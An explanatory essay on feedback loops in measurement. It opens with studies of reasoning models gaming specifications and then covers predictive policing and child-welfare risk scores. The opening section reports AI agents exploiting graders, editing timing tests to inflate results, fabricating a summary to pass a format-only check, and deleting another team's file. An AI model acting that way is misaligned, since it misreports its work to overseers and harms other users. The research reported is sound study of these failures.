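Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which exploited the tasks in 0.6 per cent of runs, has the same underlying design and early training as R1-Zero, but its later training relied mainly on worked examples instead of reinforcement learning. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference.

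Thaman also made the honest solutions harder without changing the shortcuts. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including Sonnet 4.5, which reached 1.8 per cent. Sonnet 4.5's increase could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in every model. A model's avoidance of shortcuts on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that it will avoid them on hard ones.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, using eight settings, three of which involved coding. The rate of specification gaming rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, perhaps because much of the training had used coding problems. Some of the increase came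 from greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to cheat.

Every leading model tested gamed at least some of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least often. In one setting, the agent had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article it had never seen.

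Newer models still differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent, so rates vary widely even within one company.

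These figures are not comparable with Thaman's, partly because Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly, to include crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. This was harmful and literally satisfied the request, but it is very different from copying the grader's answers.

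### Exploiting a measure and changing it

The agents controlling the boat in the lagoon and the cars on the slip road exploited scoring rules that did not change. Reward tampering, by contrast, means interfering with the process that produces the reward, for instance by altering a sensor or overwriting the stored score. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking.

Coding agents can often tamper with their grading because the programs that grade them are in the same workspace as the task. Thaman gives tampering its own category, which includes editing the program that checks the work. One agent, asked to speed up some code, reasoned that it could change the number of repetitions in the timing test, which would improve the reported speed-up even if the code was hardly any faster. Tampering was among the main kinds of exploit for o3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

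One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the same behaviour would now earn a different score. The boat earns the same points for each circuit of the lagoon, however long it has been circling. Its score is an accurate count of the targets it hit, and an engineer with a recording of the game could rescore it under a better rule. But if an agent has altered a timing test, the same code gets a better result than before. The old and new scores measure different things, so someone has to time the code independently to find out how fast it is.

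By this standard, the patrol forecast is closer to tampering than to the boat example. It changes how many offences the city records for the same amount of drug dealing, even though nobody has edited the database or redefined an offence.

The boundary is not always clear. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward could penalise tampering if its effects were visible in the environment, and tampering would then be like any other penalised action. They also mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead fooled the model evaluating it by moving between the object and the camera. The robot left the model unchanged but obstructed its view of the task.

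A customer-service test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues comes even closer to the problem of selective labels. The agent was supposed to end each conversation by giving the customer a link for rating its work. The researchers counted it as gaming if the agent left out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. An agent that does this changes who fills in the rating form without altering the form itself. Its average rating can rise with no improvement in service because the missing ratings are mostly bad.

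## Predictive policing: patrols that produce their own crime records

How much a patrol forecast changes a city's crime records depends largely on how crimes get into them. Police record discovered incidents because officers were there to see them, and reported incidents because a resident called. A forecast directly affects discovered incidents because it helps decide where officers go, but residents can call from anywhere in the city.

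For most crimes, calls from the public produce far more records than patrols do. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80 per cent of crime reports and police on the scene about 6 per cent. Drug offences are an exception, because buyers and sellers seldom call the police. A feedback loop should therefore be much stronger in forecasts of drug crime than of burglary.

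### How PredPol scores a place

PredPol's software divides a city into small boxes, 500 feet on each side in Los Angeles, and predicts a crime rate for each. Its designers borrowed the method from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Burglars, similarly, may return to a street where they have succeeded. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula as

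λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where the sum runs over every earlier incident in area r. The terms are:

- λᵣ(t), the predicted rate of incidents in area r at time t.
- μᵣ, the background rate, which is the area's long-run level of incidents.
- t − tᵢ, the time since incident i.
- ω, the speed at which an incident's effect fades.
- θ, the number of further incidents that the model expects each incident to set off. If we add up an incident's effect over all later time, the total is θ.

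With illustrative values of θ = 0.5 and ω = 0.1 per day, a new burglary raises the predicted rate by 0.05 a day at first, 0.025 after a week and 0.0025 after a month. Each incident also counts towards the background rate, so a small effect lasts longer.

The Markup reports that PredPol has defended its formula by pointing out that it doesn't include race. The formula also doesn't include where the police were, so a rise in an area's count raises the predicted rate by the same amount whether there was more crime or more officers looking for it. A small example comes from Burbank, California, where police adopted PredPol in 2014. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) mentions officers' complaints that the software sent them to obvious places, including a nearby police station when many reports had come in there.

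### What the Oakland simulation assumed

Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug records and found that it would have subjected Black residents to targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. This disparity comes from fitting a forecast to lopsided records, so it would appear without a feedback loop, even if the software ran for only one day.

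A second simulation in *To predict and serve?* produced the loop, with recorded crime rising by 20 per cent in every targeted place. Critics questioned the estimates of drug use. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from HRDAG, the research group where both of the paper's authors worked, replies that the loop would appear even if those estimates were wrong. If police find extra crime where the algorithm sends them, even perfectly representative records will become unrepresentative.

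This is correct, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the 20 per cent figure. A smaller figure might also have mattered. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation by the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham in which an extra 10 per cent of crimes noticeably shifted the parameters of a similar model. No real figure for Oakland exists, because its police dropped their plan to use the software. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, they feared it would lead to even more disproportionate arrests of minorities.

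Other critics objected that drug crime was the wrong test, since PredPol mainly forecasts property crime. Isaac points to emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crimes among those the software could predict. He also quotes the writer Cathy O'Neil, who says that police in Kent, England, added nuisance offences to PredPol during a 2013 trial and found that it predicted those best. Officers mostly find nuisance offences such as drunkenness and loitering themselves, so Kent had added the kind of record most prone to a feedback loop.

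### Drawing patrols from an urn

Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would raise the recorded crime rate. Ensign and colleagues showed that a forecast can go wrong even if officers find crime at its true rate everywhere they patrol.

Ensign and colleagues model one officer who covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each day, a ball drawn from the urn determines where the officer goes and is then put back. If the officer finds a crime, a new ball of the same colour is added. The share of red balls is therefore both A's share of recorded crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol. Ensign and colleagues treat patrols in proportion to actual crime as the correct outcome. That is debatable as public policy, but it gives a clear standard for checking the model.

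Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas. If 60 per cent of the balls are red, the officer visits A 60 per cent of the time, and on average 60 per cent of the new balls are red as well. The share of red balls therefore has no tendency to return to half. It moves up or down by chance, but each new ball changes it less as the urn fills, so it eventually settles. The final share is known to be a random draw from a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls.

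If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 6 red and 4 black, the final share of red averages 60 per cent, with a typical deviation of about 15 percentage points. With 600 red and 400 black, the average is the same but the typical deviation is only 1.5 points. A police force with long records would in effect keep its old division of patrols forever, even though the two areas have the same amount of crime. The imbalance would be greater if commanders always sent the officer to the area with more recorded crime instead of drawing at random, because the other area would get no patrols at all.

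Now suppose that a visit has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in A and an 11 per cent chance in B. If x is B's share of the balls, the odds that the next new ball belongs to B are

0.11x / 0.10(1 − x) = 1.1 × x/(1 − x)

or 1.1 times the present odds. From an even split, 52.4 per cent of new balls go to B, which is B's true share of the crime. But when B's share of the urn reaches 52.4 per cent, 54.8 per cent of new balls go to B, and so on upwards. The count combines how much crime an area has with how often the officer goes there, so B gets credit for its extra crime and then again for its extra patrols. The share can rest only at 0 or 1, and any small move away from 0 grows. Ensign and colleagues proved that every patrol ends up in B.

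The proof concerns the infinitely long run, and the effect may be too slow to matter to a police force. If we ignore chance, an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour needs about 300,000 more before B gets even two thirds of the patrols. At one visit a day, that would take nearly 8,000 years. The loop is faster if crime rates differ more, if officers find more crimes per day, or if old records drop out. PredPol trains on a recent window of records, so Ensign and colleagues gave each ball in their simulations a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day.

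The urn model used Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. The area with the most recorded drug crime started with 609 balls, the second with 379, and a third area, chosen at random, with 7. The health survey estimates put drug incidents at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 a day, so the third area had nearly two thirds as much drug use as the first but almost none of the records. In proportion to drug use, the first area should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols when paired with the second and 61.0 per cent when paired with the third. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share moved to 100 per cent in both cases.

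### What calls from residents change

That result used only discovered incidents. In a more realistic version, residents of both areas also report crimes every day, wherever the officer is. Let x now be A's share of the urn, let w_d and w_r be the weights on discovered and reported incidents, which add up to 1, and let λ_A and λ_B be the true crime rates. The average additions each day are then

for A: w_d · x · λ_A + w_r · λ_A

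for B: w_d · (1 − x) · λ_B + w_r · λ_B

The urn settles where A's share of the additions equals x. If reports have all the weight, x drops out of both lines and patrols match crime exactly. If reports have no weight, the urn runs away as before. With weights in between, the area with more crime gets somewhat too many patrols. For example, with rates of 10 and 11 per cent and equal weights, B ends up with 53.6 per cent of patrols, when 52.4 per cent would match its share of crime. The table shows the same equation's results for Oakland.

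| Share of patrols sent to the area with most records | Correct share | Discovered incidents only | Both kinds, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired with the second area | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Paired with the randomly chosen area | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

Ensign and colleagues rightly emphasise that reports do not remove the error, but the remaining error is only three to five percentage points. It is smaller still when patrols supply few of the records. If the ratio of discovered to reported incidents were 6 to 80, as in the general figures for crime, the first area's share in the first pair would settle at about 57.2 per cent, half a point too high. In this model, runaway occurs only when the forecast is built almost entirely on what patrols find.

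The run to 100 per cent is also a result about an urn model, not PredPol itself. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of records, its forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle on the correct shares. Adding reported incidents did not fix this, but discarding some of the incidents that patrols discovered brought the forecasts back to around the right level.

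### When the calls are uneven too

The urn model assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, examined what happens if they don't. As Semsar and colleagues describe the study, it simulated crimes in Bogotá, Colombia, and removed some to match how often residents of each district said they had been victims. It then removed more to match how often victims in each district reported crimes. Forecasts fitted to the remaining records placed too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes. This happened with both a PredPol-style model and a simple moving average, so switching between them would not have helped.

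Akpinar and colleagues did not model patrols, so their simulation had no feedback loop. The forecasts were wrong from the first day and would have stayed wrong in the same way. The harm also runs in the opposite direction from Oakland's, because districts where residents distrust the police or have given up on them look safer than they are and get less protection.

Residents' calls may also be partly inside the loop. Isaac cites a study by the economist Steven Levitt of 26 large American cities, in which 10 per cent more officers per head was associated with a 1.54 per cent higher rate of reporting for household thefts. If residents call more when they see more police, patrols increase reported incidents as well as discovered ones, although an effect of that size would create only a weak loop. Heavy-handed policing can instead reduce calls, and the drop would appear in a forecast as a fall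 in crime. Researchers estimated that residents of Milwaukee's minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude.

Correcting for missing calls is difficult without knowing how many there are. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's records with those of similar areas to find places where reporting looks unusual. It warns that an unusual reporting profile does not show how much crime is missing from the records.

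### The Los Angeles trial

The best field experiment on predictive policing took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. PredPol's algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a human analyst picked them on the others, but the officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day. Brantingham and Mohler had turned their research into the company PredPol, so they had an interest in the result, but they published their counts for anyone to check.

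The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in the divisions hardly changed, but police made many more arrests inside the boxes on the algorithm's days: 61 against 33 in the Foothill division, 57 against 34 in North Hollywood and 208 against 102 in Southwest.

The simplest explanation for the doubled arrests is that the algorithm chose busier places, not that a loop had started. Its boxes contained about two to three times as many reported crimes as the analysts' boxes, and arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in Foothill. The comparison used different boxes, so it doesn't show how many arrests the same box would have had with fewer patrols.

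The lack of a significant difference also doesn't rule out a real one. Across the three divisions combined, Black people made up about 49 per cent of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 56 per cent in the algorithm's. With only a few hundred arrests, chance could easily produce that gap, but a real effect of the same size could also go undetected.

Isaac reanalysed the trial and concluded the opposite, that PredPol had raised arrest rates for Black residents in all three divisions. His argument is weak because he ran significance tests on arrests per 100,000 residents, when the tests need actual numbers of events. In Foothill, Black arrests in the boxes rose from 2 to 9, which looks very large as a rate because few Black people live there. Dividing by population also can't change the comparison between the two kinds of day, since the same people lived in the division on both. His before-and-after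 analysis of monthly arrests has no comparison group, and it gives identical figures for two divisions.

The trial provides little evidence about feedback loops for two further reasons. First, PredPol's inputs were burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, mostly reported by the victims, so the extra arrests did not go into the next forecast. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if a department uses arrests or discretionary offences instead. Second, the two kinds of day alternated within the same divisions. Any record a patrol created on one day was available the next day to both the algorithm and the analyst, so a loop would have affected both sides of the comparison. The trial also did not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest, or test whether the usual pattern of arrests was biased to begin with.

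If anything, the patrols may have reduced recorded crime. At average patrol times, reported crime fell by 7.4 per cent with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5 per cent with the analysts', although the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. If patrols prevent burglaries, fewer victims call the police, and the next forecast for that box goes down. A forecast based on reported crime could therefore defeat itself, as a warning about a struggling pupil does.

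### Old and new methods in Baltimore

Critics of predictive policing often leave out what police would do without it. In their Baltimore study, Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with hot spots policing in eight simulated settings. The settings differed in the number of officers (40 or 400), whether residents reported crimes, and whether the records covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting any crime there, so two officers together had a 75 per cent chance. The simulated hot spots policing used smoothed maps of past crimes, some covering a month and others a year or more.

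PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, averaged over the 300 days, and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. But its patrols became less evenly matched to neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings. The same happened in six settings with the one-month map and in three with the longer one. By the last day, the longer map was the most accurate method in six settings. An agency that tested PredPol for only a few weeks would have seen better results than it would get later.

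Whether PredPol shifted patrols towards Black or White neighbourhoods depended on the crime records it used. It shifted them towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used records of all crimes. In the latter case, the places it over-policed most often included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly White. A loop can therefore amplify an imbalance in either direction, and the Oakland pattern does not hold everywhere. Drug arrests in Oakland were heavily concentrated in poor, non-white areas.

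In some settings, the racial gap narrowed for a while. Semsar and colleagues explain that patrols were at first concentrated in one group's neighbourhoods and then drifted towards the other's, passing through equality on the way. In a shorter study, this could have looked like a method that corrects itself.

The simulation treats the police database as a complete list of Baltimore's crimes and assumes a 40 per cent chance that residents will report each crime, whatever the neighbourhood. It therefore leaves out both the kind of skewed police records found in Oakland and the kind of uneven reporting by residents found in Bogotá. It also assumes that patrols deter no crime, which probably makes the feedback loop look stronger than it would be in practice.

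### What police forces have recorded

None of these studies followed a whole loop through a working police force. However, cases without any software provide good evidence for one link in the loop, from a change in policing to a change in recorded crime. Isaac describes how New York's police changed their approach to public marijuana smoking during the 1990s. Arrests for it rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 and moved from transit stations and tourist areas to public housing in Brooklyn and Queens. These field data show how much police strategy can change the record for an offence that officers find themselves, since nobody thinks that public smoking grew twentyfold. But a citywide crackdown is a much bigger change than an extra patrol in a 500-foot box.

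The field evidence on PredPol's own patrols is weaker, and the two findings are not directly comparable. Arrests doubled in the algorithm's boxes in Los Angeles, but that figure compares busier boxes with quieter ones. The Markup compared the same places on days with and without a prediction in 11 departments and found no difference in arrest rates. Its method is closer to a proper test for a feedback loop, but it had too few records of whether officers followed the predictions.

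Officers can also change records on purpose. According to newspaper investigations that Isaac cites, the Los Angeles police wrongly downgraded more than 14,000 violent crimes from 2005 onwards, under pressure to show falling crime at management meetings. This was also measured in the field, but most of it happened before PredPol, so PredPol did not cause it. Isaac checked the last digits of monthly property crime counts for signs of similar manipulation during the PredPol trial and found no significant increase in any of the three divisions. The method assumes that all final digits are equally common, which is doubtful for small counts, so the result is weak evidence either way.

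There is even less evidence from Britain. For *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues brought together 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to discuss uses of AI in policing. All three groups that assessed hot-spot forecasting rated it a medium risk, to be used only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. But Jorgensen and colleagues report that police forces rarely evaluate these tools or publish the results. They also say that feedback loops can increase over-policing, but they base this on the American studies, so for Britain it is an inference from how the tools work.

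*Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in spring 2020, and that Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June and Oakland in January 2021. In Britain, only two police forces had published entries in the national register of algorithmic tools by 2025. Without these entries, outsiders often cannot find out whether a force's forecasts use burglary reports, where a feedback loop is probably weak, or drug and nuisance offences, where it could be strong.

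## Child welfare screening: scores that predict the agency's own decisions

Child welfare agencies have more direct control than police do over the outcomes their models predict. A patrol forecast influences where officers look for crime, but the recorded count rises only if they find some. Several American counties score children by how likely they are to enter foster care, and the agency that uses the score also decides which families to investigate and which children to bring before a judge.

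The best-documented example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. When someone calls a hotline with concerns about a child, a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator to the family. State law requires an investigation of every report of abuse, so the tool's score can only affect the other reports, which mostly allege neglect and make up about four fifths of the total.

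### How the county makes the score

The developers of Allegheny County's screening tool started with nearly 77,000 hotline reports from 2010 to 2014 and 800 facts about the people in them, according to the county's review of research on the tool (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The facts include earlier reports to the agency, jail and juvenile probation records, mental health treatment and birth records. The model uses them to estimate the probability that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that target because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect.

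The developers then turned the probabilities into scores from 1 to 20 by ranking the children in their test data and dividing the list into twenty equal groups. A child who scores 20 has an estimated probability as high as those of the top 5 per cent of children in the older reports. Even so, courts remove fewer than half of the children with the top score.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and HRDAG, the group behind the Oakland study, audited the tool. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* points out that screeners never see a separate score for each child. In its example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The household receives a score of 18, even if the caller was worried only about the youngest.

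A score of 18 or more triggers the "high-risk protocol" if at least one child is under 16. The screener then sees that label instead of a number, and the software sets the decision to "screen in" unless a supervisor overrides it. If every score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the default is to drop the report. In all other cases the screener sees the number and decides freely.

The label is therefore removal rather than maltreatment. Developers need a proxy because much maltreatment never comes to anyone's attention. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), which reports a trial of a similar tool in Colorado, describes foster care as one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own records. A judge has to approve it, which is a real check. But judges rule only on the cases the agency brings, so the label depends on what the agency did as well as on what happened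 to the child.

The proxy does correlate with harm. The blog post *Using algorithms in child welfare* (Child Welfare Monitor, 2023) quotes a comparison of Allegheny's scores with hospital records, in which the 5 per cent of children with the highest scores had almost three times the injury rate of the lowest-scoring half.

### How a score can help cause a removal

Suppose 100 children have high scores. If investigators visited all their families, courts would eventually remove 10 of them, and if investigators visited none, courts would remove 3 after later reports. If screeners send investigators to half of the families at random, we should expect 6.5 removals. If the high-risk protocol raises that share to 90 per cent, we should expect 9.3. Removals among high-scoring children have then risen by more than 40 per cent, and the high scores look more accurate, even though the parents' behaviour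 hasn't changed.

I made up those numbers for illustration, but the gap between them is realistic.

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) found that, before the county adopted the tool, children were removed from their homes about a third as often after a dropped report as after an investigated one. This difference overstates the effect of investigation itself, because part of it comes from screeners' tendency to select the more serious reports for investigation.

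The county's main answer to this worry is that investigators never see the score, so it cannot affect their assessment or the decision to remove a child. Hiding the score does prevent an investigator from finding danger because the score led them to expect it. But the score still influences whether an investigator visits at all, so it can still affect the outcome it predicts.

The same thing can happen with low scores. If a screener drops a report because the score is low, nobody visits, and the child is unlikely to enter foster care. The low score then looks correct even if someone is harming the child.

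The tool may also create a feature loop, because its inputs include earlier contact with the agency. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that children's scores had shifted upwards between 2015–16 and 2019–20, as expected from a feature loop. However, a change in the kinds of reports people made could have had the same effect.

Removing a child from home changes the child's life as well as the record, but as evidence of maltreatment, a removal has the same weakness as a drug arrest, because it depends on where the agency looked.

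### What the later versions learned from

Retraining creates a feedback loop only if the new version learns from cases that the old one influenced. This did not happen in the Allegheny tool's first five years. Version 2 replaced the original in December 2018, but its developers again used reports from 2010 to 2014, before the tool existed. The ACLU's auditors found that a slightly updated model in use in July 2021, which they call version 2.1, was built with nearly the same data.

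The county has since moved to version 3. The auditors received its weights but not its training data, and the county's 2024 review gives dates only for the data behind the original model. Neither the audit nor the review shows whether version 3 was trained on reports made after 2016.

If it did, families who resemble those already investigated could receive a growing share of the top scores, much as one of two areas could receive a growing share of a fixed number of patrols. The loop would probably not push every family above 18, because the developers cut the ranking into equal groups. Each score covers about 5 per cent of the children in the test data, however many removals there are.

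The auditors' complaint about feedback applies even if the tool is never retrained. They ask how anyone can measure the tool's accuracy when the outcome "is informed by the tool, creating a feedback loop". They are right that removals after 2016 are a compromised test of the score, but they inferred this from the design and did not measure the size of the effect.

### How much screeners rely on the score

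The loop also requires the score to change decisions. Researchers could test whether it did because a software fault made the tool display some wrong scores during its first year. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the wrong ones on their screens. Screeners could look up much of the same family history themselves, so they would probably have made many of the same decisions without a score.

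However, the same study found that decisions moved closer to the model's assessments after the launch. The county's review also cites an early finding that supervisors overrode only about a quarter of the default screen-ins.

The influence looks weaker in other places. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they noticed very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said it put too much weight on the past and missed the context, and they rarely changed their decision to fit it.

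Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used a technical limit in a large western county, where teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports. It had no effect on higher-risk reports, and the overall effect faded with time. A feedback loop in that county would therefore work mainly through low-risk reports that teams do not investigate.

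Allegheny's default for high scores should strengthen its feedback loop, and investigations did become more common, as expected. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 from after October 2019, excluding reports of abuse. The share of reports that led to an investigation rose by 2 percentage points, almost entirely because of children under the high-risk protocol.

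Among investigated children, the share removed from their homes within 180 days fell by 2.7 percentage points, or a third. It also fell by a third in abuse cases, where the tool plays no part in the decision to investigate, so the cause was probably something other than the tool, such as other changes in the agency or the COVID-19 pandemic. These results are evidence against a large feedback loop, but a general fall in removals could have hidden a small one.

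### Racial gaps, and errors that nobody can see

Many critics expected the tool to worsen racial disparities. Black people make up 13.5 per cent of Allegheny's population, but more than half of the reports to the agency involve a Black child. The ACLU's audit found that the rules would label 33 per cent of Black households high-risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households.

Two groups of researchers then studied the racial gap in screening when people use the tool, but they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues found that screeners using the tool produced a smaller gap than following the tool strictly would have. The Associated Press reported that these researchers had found workers disagreeing with the scores about a third of the time, and that the county called the research "hypothetical". Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans,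 and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that screeners using the tool produced a smaller gap than screeners without it. Both findings can be true if people and the tool together produce a smaller gap than either would alone.

Before the county adopted the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a report about a Black child than one about a white child. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool cut this gap by 3.3 points. They also estimate that it cut the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48 per cent. One of their two methods used abuse reports as a comparison group. The county's 2024 review still gives an earlier draft's figure of 73 per cent for the reduction in the removal gap. Two of the three authors have a stake in the result. Vaithianathan led the team that won the contract to build the tool, and Putnam-Hornstein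 was a member, according to the county's page on the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also report that screeners made fewer errors with the tool, for both Black and white children. They count an investigation that leads to no removal as a false positive, and a dropped report followed by a removal as a false negative. Removal is the agency's own action, so this measure of error has the same problem as the tool's predictions, as the table shows.

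| What would happen to the child | If screeners investigate | If screeners drop the report |
|---|---|---|
| Removal either way | Counts as correct | Counts as an error |
| Removal only after an investigation | Counts as correct | Counts as correct |
| No removal either way | Counts as an error | Counts as correct |

The screener's decision always appears correct for children in the middle row, whose removal depends on that decision. An investigation leads to a removal, which appears to justify the visit, while a dropped report leads to no removal, which appears to justify dropping it. The fall in errors is an improvement for children in the other two rows, but it cannot show whether the tool led to the right decisions for children in the middle row, for whom the decision matters most.

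### A trial judged by hospital records

Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by using hospital records, which the agency does not produce. Their trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 in Larimer County, Colorado, and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Vaithianathan's team built the tool, which again predicted removal within two years and was trained on reports from 2010 to 2014.

Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed new reports and decided which families to investigate. The researchers randomly assigned households to two groups, and teams could look up children's scores for only one of them. Children who were reported again stayed in their original group. No score triggered a default decision, and investigators could not see the scores. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

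The main outcome was an index of six kinds of hospital visit that doctors and researchers associate with maltreatment, including injuries, exposure to drugs and emergency visits that proper care could have prevented. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 5 per cent of the time. Injury admissions fell by 21 per cent, from about 17 per 100 children to 13, and the corresponding probability for that fall was about 7 per cent. A February 2025 version of the paper reported a 29 per cent fall in injuries.

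This evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes was significant at the 5 per cent level. Hospital records are not fully independent of the agency, since an investigator may send a child to a doctor, so Grimon and Mills excluded visits in the first 30 days. They found no significant drop in hospital visits overall, which suggests that families had not started avoiding hospitals.

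The tool helped because investigations shifted towards children who were coming to harm, whatever their score. Teams investigated about the same number of families with and without it, and high-scoring children were no more likely to get a visit when the team could see their scores. The model does not use the current allegation, and Grimon and Mills suggest that its quick summary of a family's history left the team more time to consider that allegation.

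If the score did not steer investigations towards high-scoring children, it had little chance of making its own predictions come true. Grimon and Mills detected no effect on removals, but only 2 per cent of the children went into foster care during the trial. With so few cases, they had only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting a 15 per cent change, so they could easily have missed a modest feedback loop.

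New reports to the agency did not change detectably either. Evaluators who used only the agency's records could have concluded that the tool did nothing for children.

### A trial in which placements rose

The second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), had a different result. It covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and for a random group of cases they saw a risk score alongside the usual records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

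The implications for feedback depend on what the score predicts. Vaithianathan's centre also built Northampton's tool, and the centre's 2021 announcement, *CSDA contracted to build decision aid tool for Northampton County, PA*, mentions only "future child welfare involvement". According to a local news report, *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate*, county officials at a public demonstration described a model that predicts whether a child will enter out-of-home care within the next year. They put the chance at roughly 1 per cent for children in the "very low" risk band and 38 per cent for those in the "very high" band.

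The news report describes an earlier trial run, so we have to infer that the randomised trial used the same model. If it did, Baron and colleagues measured a performative effect in a working agency, because showing officials a forecast of placement made placement more common among the children with the highest forecasts. Officials saw scores for a random selection of cases, so differences between the children cannot easily explain the result. None of the policing studies has evidence this direct that a forecast affects the label it predicts.

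This is only one step in the loop. To complete it, the county would have to retrain the model on those placements or use them to judge its accuracy. Suppose that 38 of every 100 very-high-risk children would enter care without the score and 45 with it. The model would then separate high-risk from low-risk children better than before, and a retrained version would forecast a 45 per cent chance of placement for similar children.

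The earlier trial in Northampton could have had the opposite effect on low scores. When a screener wanted to drop a report, a supervisor ran it through the model and did not have to read the file if the score was between 1 and 8. A child in danger with a low score could therefore lose a second chance of being noticed, and without a placement, the low score would have looked right.

### A loop, or help for the right children?

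The rise in placements is consistent with two explanations. High scores may have made supervisors nervous, leading the county to remove children who would have been safe at home. Or the scores may have drawn attention to children in real danger whom supervisors would otherwise have overlooked. Either would increase placements among high-scoring children, so placement data cannot distinguish between them.

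The drop in later reports favours the second explanation. If the extra placements and services had gone to families that did not need them, there would have been little maltreatment to prevent, so little reason for reports to fall. Services can also bring families into contact with more professionals who must report suspected abuse, which would tend to increase reports.

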